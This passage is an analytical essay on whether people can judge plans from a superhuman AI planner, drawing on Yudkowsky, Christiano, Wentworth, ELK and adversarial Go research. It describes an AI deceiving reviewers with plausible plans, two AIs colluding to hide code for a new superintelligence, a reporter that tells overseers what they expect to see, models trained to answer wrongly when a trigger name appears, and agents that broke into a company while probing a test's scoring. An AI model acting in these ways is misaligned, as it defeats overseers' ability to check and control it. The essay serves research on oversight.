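The premises could support a strong conclusion or a weaker one. The strong conclusion is that a reviewer learns nothing by inspecting the plan, so approving it is purely an act of trust in the planner. The weaker one is that the reviewer learns something, but too little given the stakes. They might reject some plans because of their contents, but if they approved a dangerous one, they would still be relying mainly on the planner. Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with both. He says in point 29 that people can't determine by inspection whether the consequences will be good, but in point 30 he says only that they can't work out all the results.

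The planner's wider search supports only the weaker conclusion. Because of it, the reviewers can't tell whether the planner passed over a safer plan or foresee what it will do where the plan leaves a choice open, but they can still judge the steps they understand. Premise 2 doesn't support the stronger conclusion either, since someone who knows part of the world can recognise some harmful steps. If a plan for cleaning a reservoir calls for a ton of arsenic, a reviewer can reject the plan no matter who wrote it.

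The missing facts come closer to making inspection useless, but only for steps like the air conditioner. Even the tenth-century householder could learn from the drawing that the machine needs a hole in the wall but not a fire.

The strong conclusion also depends on deception, which Yudkowsky discusses in point 31. He argues that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people. If a planner with harmful aims could always write a plan that looked as good as an honest one, finding no fault would be no evidence of safety, because the reviewer would find none in either case. This would be hard to do, since the planner must predict what every reviewer will notice and cause the harm without any step that they would recognise as harmful. If it sometimes fails, the reviewer's approval is some evidence of safety, and one can calculate how much from the miss rate,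 the share of harmful plans that the reviewer approves.

The weaker conclusion doesn't assume a perfect deceiver, but it does depend on a premise about stakes. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the essay that engineers can normally fail and try again, whereas a failure with a sufficiently powerful AGI would leave nobody alive to make a second attempt. A reviewer who catches nine bad plans in ten may be good enough for the warehouse, where missing the tenth means losing a week's deliveries, but not for a plan that could kill everyone.

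He says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. For him, then, inspection has a much worse problem than failing to provide proof.

Having a person approve every step doesn't remove the difficulty. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by a member of MIRI's staff, considers an AI system in which people carry information between its parts by hand. These people take part in the system's reasoning without necessarily understanding what it implies, so they may not be able to avoid a dangerous step. If they also do the system's physical work, they are simply its means of acting. A reviewer who signs each page of a plan they can't follow is in much the same position.

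### The forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It relies on the same idea that one can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, applies this idea first to games against Stockfish, then to AI that acts in the real world, whatever its goal.

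The book divides predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". Predicting which numbers will come up in a lottery is a hard call, but predicting that a given ticket won't win is an easy one. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes this passage and thinks it is a great starting point, but complains that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law.

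The complaint is justified. The ice cube melts and the pinball ends up in the hole because almost all the paths lead to those outcomes. The forecast about superintelligence, like the one about Stockfish, rests on assumptions about the agent's goal and its lead over whatever opposes it. We can predict that the ice cube will melt without such assumptions, so its predictability doesn't make the forecast about superintelligence any more reliable.

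A chapter called "We'd Lose" applies the distinction to a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a very easy call" that the superintelligence could win, but a hard call how it would do so. Their best guess is that it would use technology we didn't know was possible, as guns were to the Aztecs. The chapter also imagines someone teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. As in the air conditioner example, the blacksmith doesn't understand the design, but here he is also the one building it.

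Even easy calls can be wrong. The book acknowledges this with the case of Vesna Vulović, who survived when the airliner she was aboard broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death.

The claim that people can't check a plan also appears in the supplement, applied to research. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its statement that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing against the suggestion that people could have AI systems do alignment research and then use the results. Kraus finds the statement rather bold and answers that near-future systems might be capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. That is a reason to trust some planners, but it doesn't show that people could tell a good proposal from a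 bad one.

### A dispute about the forecast

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence but disputes that it would then get its way. The review argues that some systems, such as living organisms, wars and elections, are too complex for anyone ever to fully understand or control, however clever they are. The book it reviews makes a similar point about evolution, arguing that nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail. The reviewer asks why a superintelligence should then be able to design new forms of life almost at will, when it would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

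If the planner needs experiments, it doesn't know the plan's full results in advance either. Even a planner with excellent intentions would get things wrong, so trusting it would be less of a guarantee. This lowers confidence in the outcome, but it doesn't by itself make the reviewer a better judge of the plan. The experiments do help the reviewer in another way, because real-world tests produce results that are visible to other people, who can withhold approval of the next stage until they have seen them.

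The review also objects to chess as a model. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules are simple, and the two sides start with equal forces, whereas an AI that set out to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill held the power, because the scientists' ideas were of little use without the resources of a state. Kraus likewise thinks intelligence is not the same as power, and suggests having cheap language models continuously read a more capable system's outputs and memories for signs of malice.

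A chess player who doesn't want to lose to an engine can run their own copy and play the moves it recommends, which gives them about an even chance. Understanding AI therefore argues that the comparison that matters is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. A reviewer could similarly ask another system about the plan.

Yudkowsky rejects this in point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AIs could work out how to cooperate against their users. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the design. The designer includes hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can see this code but humans can't, and thechance of a share gives the checker a reason to approve the design. Kraus replies that aligning AI systems might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment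 needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

Trusting a chess engine such as Stockfish is hardly a problem, because everyone knows its goal. It can confirm in seconds that a rook sacrifice proposed by another engine is sound, though a club player who accepts its answer may still not see why. The player now trusts the engine that checked the move instead of the one that proposed it. This is an improvement if the checker's goals are better known or if the two engines are unlikely to share a fault.

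Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the book on different grounds. They say a theory is in effect unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none that can be tested on earlier systems. Forecasts that give an outcome but not the path to it are especially open to this charge, because they leave little to check along the way. The forecast about Stockfish can be tested because the engine has played enough games to show how often it wins. A superintelligence would have no such record when the first reviewer had to decide whether to approve its plan.

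### Planners with different goals

Even if the view is right and reviewers can't learn anything useful by reading a plan, they don't necessarily have to reject every plan. Imagine that two equally capable planners each propose a way to end a drought, but only one shares the reviewers' goals, and the other wants the water for something else. The reviewers can't follow either plan, and neither contains a step that looks wrong to them. They should still expect a good result from the planner that shares their goals and a bad one from the other, because a capable planner tends to get what it wants.

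In that situation, the chance of a good result depends on how likely the planner is to share the reviewers' goals. If they put this at 80% and think the planner is capable enough to achieve its goals either way, they should expect a good result with 80% probability. Reading the plan and learning nothing from it doesn't change that figure. Neither does switching to a more capable planner that is equally likely to share their goals, though the good result might then be better and the bad one might be worse.

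Being unable to judge a plan doesn't make the planner easier to judge. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* cites cognitive uncontainability as a reason developers will struggle to give an AGI goals that are even good enough to prevent disasters, since they can't easily anticipate all the ways the AGI could cause one. A reviewer who would not recognise a hazard in a plan could not have listed it among the things for the planner to avoid.

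Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a superintelligence built with current methods to be alien to ours. They don't think friendly conversation is much evidence against this, because developers train their systems to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour like this. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. They also argue that training adjusts an AI's whole network directly, much as learning adjusts a brain, so its values should be fairly predictable from what it is trained on. A commenter on their essay replies that human-like goals would not be enough to make an AI safe, since a single person who became superintelligent would probably have selfish preferences and would also be dangerous.

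This disagreement is about the planner's goals and doesn't depend on whether people can check its plans. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about inspection, agree with Barnett and colleagues about what training does, and still approve a plan they couldn't understand.

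## The view that the plan's content can still be judged

Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, so his defence of checking doesn't assume that planners will be harmless. He takes Yudkowsky to say that people couldn't check a pivotal act proposed by an AI, and he calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says it doesn't match what he knows of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

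If so, reviewers are usually in the position of the club player who could check the solution to the checkmate puzzle but not find it. Failing to predict a plan shows that the reviewer could not have found it, but the reviewer may still be able to judge it.

A reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields. Christiano answered that a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Seeing that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is much easier than inventing it. Checking how data from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim is easier than building the collider, and someone with a quantum computer can test whether it works by running experiments on it. He thought the same was true of philosophy and futurism, but noted that other people's intuitions differ there.

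Some of Christiano's examples assume a reviewer who does much more than read a written plan. Judging software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can run it, ask the programmer to explain what they did, and get good tests along with the code. Machine learning papers usually contain too little data for a reader to judge the result, so the reader also needs the code or an independent replication.

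Wei gives more everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anybody can quickly tell whether the site is working. That quick check can miss problems, though, because a user can see that the photos load but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

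### Three kinds of plan

Whether a proof or a forced checkmate works depends only on its steps and on fixed rules that the reviewer knows. The reviewer can check every step and, if all of them are valid, approve the plan even if its author is a known liar.

The tenth-century householder couldn't judge the air conditioner from its drawing, but could learn the missing physics firsthand by pushing a piston into a closed cylinder and feeling the metal grow warm. An engineer could then run the machine for a month in an empty shed, where an ammonia leak would hurt nobody. People can therefore judge a device that relies on physics unknown to them if they can learn the physics in time and test the device on a small scale.

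Learning enough to judge something can still take more work than making it. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a good cipher must resist.

Suppose a planner proposes to replace a country's unemployment benefit with a subsidy for low-paid jobs. The legislators can understand every clause without learning any new physics. But they can learn much less from the plan about its effects, which depend on how millions of employers and workers respond, and nobody has a good model of that. A trial in one town would help, but it wouldn't show what happens when every employer in the country adjusts its wages. Some effects, such as changes in what young people choose to train for, would also take ten years to appear.

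Many real plans combine parts that reviewers can check in advance with parts they can't. If a plan proposes cleaning up an oil spill with an engineered microbe, reviewers might be able to check the chemistry on paper and test the biology in a tank, but they can't fully test how the microbe behaves in the sea without releasing it.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Proofs should be the best case for Christiano's view, and mathematicians now have many on which to test it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem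 in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed that proof when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared.

Some of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, no matter who wrote the proof. A human reader still has to check that the theorem in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, and that the author hasn't added an assumption or told Lean to accept a step without proof. This is usually less work than checking the whole proof, because a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

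About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family contains one main result, roughly 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular theorem has to check whether it has one, and OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could be faulty.

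Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The sign error fits Christiano's view well, since confirming a wrong sign is much easier than writing the paper that contains it. But it doesn't show how many errors remain in papers that no specialist has yet read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, his concern is with the proofs that Lean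 hasn't checked.

Some of the papers are hard for people to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Checking a proof may be easier than finding it, but people may still be unable to keep up with a planner that produces hundreds at a time. When OpenAI released ten results in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it said that it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness, but it calls the October manuscripts raw research data. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not vouch for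 the contents.

There is a further catch, which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate with a school-level example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed that the theorem was true, but the proof on paper was as wrong as before.

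They found a similar mismatch in a proof OpenAI had announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

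The mismatch matters to someone who wants to build on the paper's lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The same would apply to any plan with a certificate, because the certificate covers only the version the machine checked.

Even with those cautions, the Navier–Stokes case supports Christiano. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. By contrast, OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists was convinced of it. Until they publish it, everyone else can only decide how far to trust OpenAI and the committee.

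### Faults the buyer doesn't notice

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that Christiano is wrong about checking and that most of their other disagreements follow from this one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers household objects such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He says that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed, that made his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

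He and Christiano had once argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside seeps in through gaps to replace it. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never find out why the rest of the flat stays warm. A modern buyer knows far more physics than the tenth-century householder and can run the machine for as long as they like, but neither helps if they never think to check the far end of the room.

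Several readers replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, whereas Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing. A person who can't pick out the best chair in a shop would do even worse at building one. Another reader pointed out that it is very easy to check the main thing about a chair, which is that one can sit on it, just as anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks.

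The readers are right about what Christiano said, but the distinction also limits how much his claim helps a reviewer. Checking a plan could be a hundred times easier than producing it and still be too hard. A shopper is better off with a mediocre chair than with none, so it makes sense for them to compare buying a chair with making their own. Someone deciding whether to approve a dangerous plan can reject it, and needs to know how likely they are to have missed something.

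Wentworth replies to the readers that people can safely hand over the properties that are easy to check, but that those are rarely all the properties that matter. With a powerful AI, the review would fail if even one property were both necessary for survival and hard to check. His suggested examples are whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it is building another AI. One reader objected that "strategic deception" covers many different things, some of which people will be able to detect, and that each one they detect is evidence about whether the system is dangerous and about how to train the next one. That is a good reason to keep checking, though the reader also thought that selecting for honest behaviour would probably add little with today's understanding.

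A client who orders software is in a similar position. The contractor sends back a large amount of C code, and the client wants to know that it does what they asked and has no security holes. There are tools for proving this kind of thing, but the client must first state exactly what the code should do, and Wentworth says that in practice this takes at least as much work as writing the code. (The theorem in Lean raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.)

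Christiano answers that a hole is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real if a second AI system points to it. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking C programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone showed it to them.

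This gives the client a task that people can do, provided that something else finds the flaws, but the client still has no way to know when to stop. After confirming and fixing forty flaws, the client can't be sure that none are left. Alfred Kempe made an honest mistake in his proof of the four colour theorem, and mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the error.

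### One program and every program

Many people believe that checking is easier than solving because of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the conjecture implies that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth also objects that this compares checking with solving only for problems where checking is already easy.

His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no procedure can correctly check, for every program, whether it will halt.

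No single method can determine for every program whether it halts, but a reviewer only has to judge the program in front of them. If it just prints "hello", they can see that it halts. Christiano says that if a program doesn't obviously halt, he would send it back and ask for another. His example is a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops when it finds one. A reviewer can reject that program without settling whether arithmetic is consistent. Similarly, the reviewer of a plan only has to judge the plan they are given, not sort all possible plans into good and bad, and they can insist on a plan they are able to judge.

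The author can also supply something that makes the check easier. Working out by hand whether 8,633 is the product of two primes takes a while, but if the author adds "89 × 97", checking takes a minute. When a number has hundreds of digits, even computers may be unable to find its factors, but multiplying the factors is still easy. Similarly, a Lean proof makes a theorem easier to check.

A reviewer who sends back whatever they can't follow would also send back good moves like Deep Blue's rook sacrifice. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the planner can find a plan that is both clear and good enough. Yudkowsky thinks that no plan strong enough to save the world can be checked, so he would expect the reviewer to keep sending plans back forever.

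The difficulty about "every" can also arise within a single plan. The claim that a program has no security hole covers every input an attacker might try. A commenter gave the example of a plan that might hide a coded message with terrible consequences. Even when there is no such message, a reviewer who sees the whole plan can't easily confirm its absence. Approval usually requires some confidence that a plan contains nothing harmful, which is much harder to confirm than the presence of a certain step.

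The problem gets worse if the author is trying to deceive. Someone could write a program that seems certain to run forever but halts because of a subtle trick. Christiano strongly expects that another person or AI could point out the trick and that he would see it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly not know about tricks they couldn't follow even when shown them, so having seen none is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano responded by looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice says that a program has a security hole and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

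Christiano has the stronger argument in that exchange when the plan concerns software, because anyone can repeat a break-in on a copy of the program, whereas a government can't test a new benefit system on a copy of the country. Wentworth describes a similar problem on a smaller scale, in which a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. When the launch fails, the worker who made the yellow connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether it caused the failure.

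### Asking the planner what it expects

A planner that proposes the wage subsidy presumably expects employers to react in a certain way, since it chose this plan over others. The reviewers might therefore ask the planner what it thinks will happen instead of trying to work out the consequences from the clauses. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded.

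The report's example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system operates the vault's complicated defences, and people watch the diamond through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera would show after any given sequence of actions, and the people approve a sequence if the predicted video looks good. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent somewhere in its internal calculations that a picture has replaced the diamond. The report calls this latent knowledge, which is something the system has worked out that doesn't appear in its output.

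To get at it, the developers would train another component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Unfortunately, at least two quite different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
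- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

They disagree only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer for training. A reporter that has passed every test might therefore still answer that the diamond is safe when it is gone.

The report proposes ways to favour the direct translator and then looks for a situation in which each would fail. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But translating could be more complicated if the predictor represents the world in terms very unlike ours. No method in the report survived every such counterexample.

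If the method worked, reviewers would no longer need to follow the steps of a plan, but they would need a reason to believe answers they can't check. They would have to trust the planner to be honest, or trust the training meant to make its reporter honest. This still requires less trust than relying on the planner's goals, because a planner that wanted the diamond stolen but answered truthfully would reveal the plot if the reviewers asked the right question, and they could then refuse the plan. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* compared the reviewers to a customer who has only a vague idea of the app they want and must rely on the programmer to tell them what to ask. Even an honest planner can report only what it knows, so its forecast will be wrong if it has misjudged the employers.

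In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new approaches to the problem. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, mostly for partial progress. Later that year it tried a different approach, asking why the predictor predicts a good video. Normally the reason is that the diamond is there. If a new plan leads to the same prediction for a different reason, the system would raise an alarm, even if nobody could say what the new reason was. This requires an exact account of the reason for a prediction. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu set out that problem in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) but did not solve it.

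Other researchers have looked for latent knowledge in language models. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that behaved as truth should, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) then showed that many patterns unrelated to truth also meet this condition, and that the method could pick up something else, such as the opinion of a character in the text. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered most of the accuracy that the wrong answers concealed, even on questions harder than those used to train it. The researchers could tell that the classifier was working because they knew the right answers to all of these questions, but the people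 watching the vault had no such way to check.

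## The view that trusting the planner's goals is not enough

Reviewers who can't follow a plan may still approve it because they believe the planner wants what they want. In the drought example, an 80% chance that the planner shared their goals gave them an 80% chance of a good result. This assumes that a capable planner with the right goals always produces a good result. But such a planner might damage things its goals don't cover, or misjudge what will happen. It might also have options that the reviewers have never formed any wishes about.

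### What the goal leaves out

A club player can be almost certain that Stockfish will beat them but have no idea whether it will still have both its knights at the end. Stockfish will give up either knight if that improves its chances of winning, so the player can't predict which pieces will survive just from knowing that it is trying to win.

Suppose a village asks a planner to rid its valley of malaria, which infects 1,000 people a year. The planner considers only the number of infections, and it finds two plans that cost the same. Handing out bed nets and medicine would leave 100 infections a year. Draining the marsh where the mosquitoes breed would leave 50, but it would also kill the fish that the village lives on. The planner chooses to drain the marsh because that leaves fewer infections. Since it gives the fish no weight, it would make the same choice even if draining the marsh prevented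 only one more infection than the nets and medicine. The villagers were right to expect malaria to fall, but they would have preferred the nets and medicine.

A more capable planner could make this worse. Fish and mosquitoes both need the marsh, so the plans that do most against the mosquitoes tend to harm the fish. A planner that searched further might find a poison that cut infections to ten a year but killed everything in the water. If a plan's effect on the fish were unrelated to its effect on malaria, the planner's choice would on average be no worse for the fish than a plan picked at random.

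The villagers could add the fish to the goal, but the planner might then destroy the reeds they use for their roofs. They would have to list everything they care about, or find a planner that already cares about all of it. The objection doesn't apply to that kind of planner, because it would weigh the fish as the villagers do. "The planner has good goals" can therefore mean either that it wants the result they asked for or that it cares about everything they care about. A long record of curing diseases is good evidence that a planner wants to cure diseases, but much weaker evidence that it cares about fish.

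Reading the plan can reveal side effects. A villager who has no idea how many infections would remain can read "drain the marsh" and know what that would do to the fish. This only works for side effects the reviewer understands, so the tenth-century householder would still have missed the danger of the ammonia.

People can also be wrong about what a planner's goal is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Their operators had assumed they had a different goal.

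### Twelve bounces

Even a planner that cared about everything the reviewers care about would have to foresee what its plan would do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that in some cases no amount of intelligence would make this possible. Their argument concerns chaotic systems, in which any small uncertainty about the present state grows exponentially with time. The weather is the standard example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

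Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. Suppose that the ball's path is uncertain by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, two paths that are d apart strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R, and they leave it in directions that differ by at least twice that. By the time they have covered the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

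(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger adds that quantum mechanics rules out preparing the ball much more precisely than to the width of an atom.

The same formula shows that measuring more precisely helps little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after four bounces, and someone who knows it a million times more precisely loses track of it after twelve.

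A club player lacks the skill to predict Deep Blue's moves, but predicting the pinball's path would require a measurement that nobody can make. A plan that succeeds only if the ball goes left on the thirteenth bounce is unreliable, however intelligent or well-intentioned the planner is.

Heninger and Johnson think that some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If the effect is large, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate. This would reassure reviewers who worry that a planner might word its plan to win them over. But a commenter replied that people manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent. A con artist only needs a story that works often enough and doesn't have to predict exactly what a victim will say.

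### Steering and robust plans

Heninger says that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong objected that controlling a system doesn't require predicting it in detail. Heninger's own account of professional pinball is a good example. Professionals keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. One reader passed on the claim that the best players can go for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired.

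An agent can also correct errors before they grow. One commenter's example was the plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if control systems didn't keep adjusting it. Those systems are very fast, though not very clever. In the pinball example, someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to correct an error that had grown fivefold. If they waited for twelve bounces, the error would have grown by a factor of 244 million.

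Some plans work whatever happens, as when a town that can't predict next year's floods builds its houses on higher ground. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* said that people with a trustworthy AI would ask it for plans to solve their problems, and that it would find plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

The critics are right that Heninger's calculation sets no upper limit on a skilled player's score, because it describes a ball that nobody touches. But steering and building on higher ground are very different for a reviewer. The reviewer can check on a map whether the new houses would be above the flood, while a plan to watch the ball and correct its course leaves every correction to the planner.

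The planner also has to keep steering because, as one commenter pointed out, a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants soon after the controller loses contact with it. Requiring reviewers to approve each correction can make the plan fail. If an error becomes serious within a day and approval takes a week, every correction will come too late, even if it was right when the planner proposed it. Reviewers therefore have to choose between slowing the planner down and letting it make some corrections without approval.

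### A trap for superhuman Go programs

Planners can also be wrong in domains where nothing is hidden or chaotic. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its next move.

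Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it found a different weakness.

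In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has plenty of chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo remains confident of victory many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

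The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used for KataGo. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Human experts have learned the ring trap and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Fixing the weakness has proved difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding positions with the trap to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that training the adversary further raised its win rate against a defended version from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence. More search reduced KataGo's losses but didn't eliminate them. *Beyond the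 Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attack won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. The developer added positions from that attack to the training, but another adversary then won 56% of its games at the higher setting.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own:

- **Repeated rounds.** KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
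- **A new kind of network.** They trained a program from scratch on a vision transformer, a different design of neural network from KataGo's, in case the old design was causing the problem. It lost 78% of games to an adversary at the same search setting.

Most of the successful attacks were versions of the ring trap. To a human, these versions differ only slightly and are about equally hard to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

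The defences did help against known attacks. Defending against any one of them takes little compute, and the program from the nine rounds rarely lost to the earlier adversaries. One new attack won 81% of games against that program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The failures occur in positions that an opponent has set up on purpose, so they don't show that KataGo often blunders in ordinary games.

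Still, KataGo had the goal its users wanted, which was to win. An amateur who knew the trap could have rejected its moves and saved the ring, so in these positions KataGo isn't instrumentally efficient relative to that amateur, even though it is vastly better at Go. Asking KataGo what it expected would not have helped, because an honest answer would have been that it was winning.

An amateur who didn't know the trap might notice that the ring was in danger but, knowing that KataGo is superhuman, conclude that it was abandoning the ring for some deep reason. That conclusion is usually right with a strong planner, but here it would lead the amateur to approve the losing move.

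### Chess without a knight

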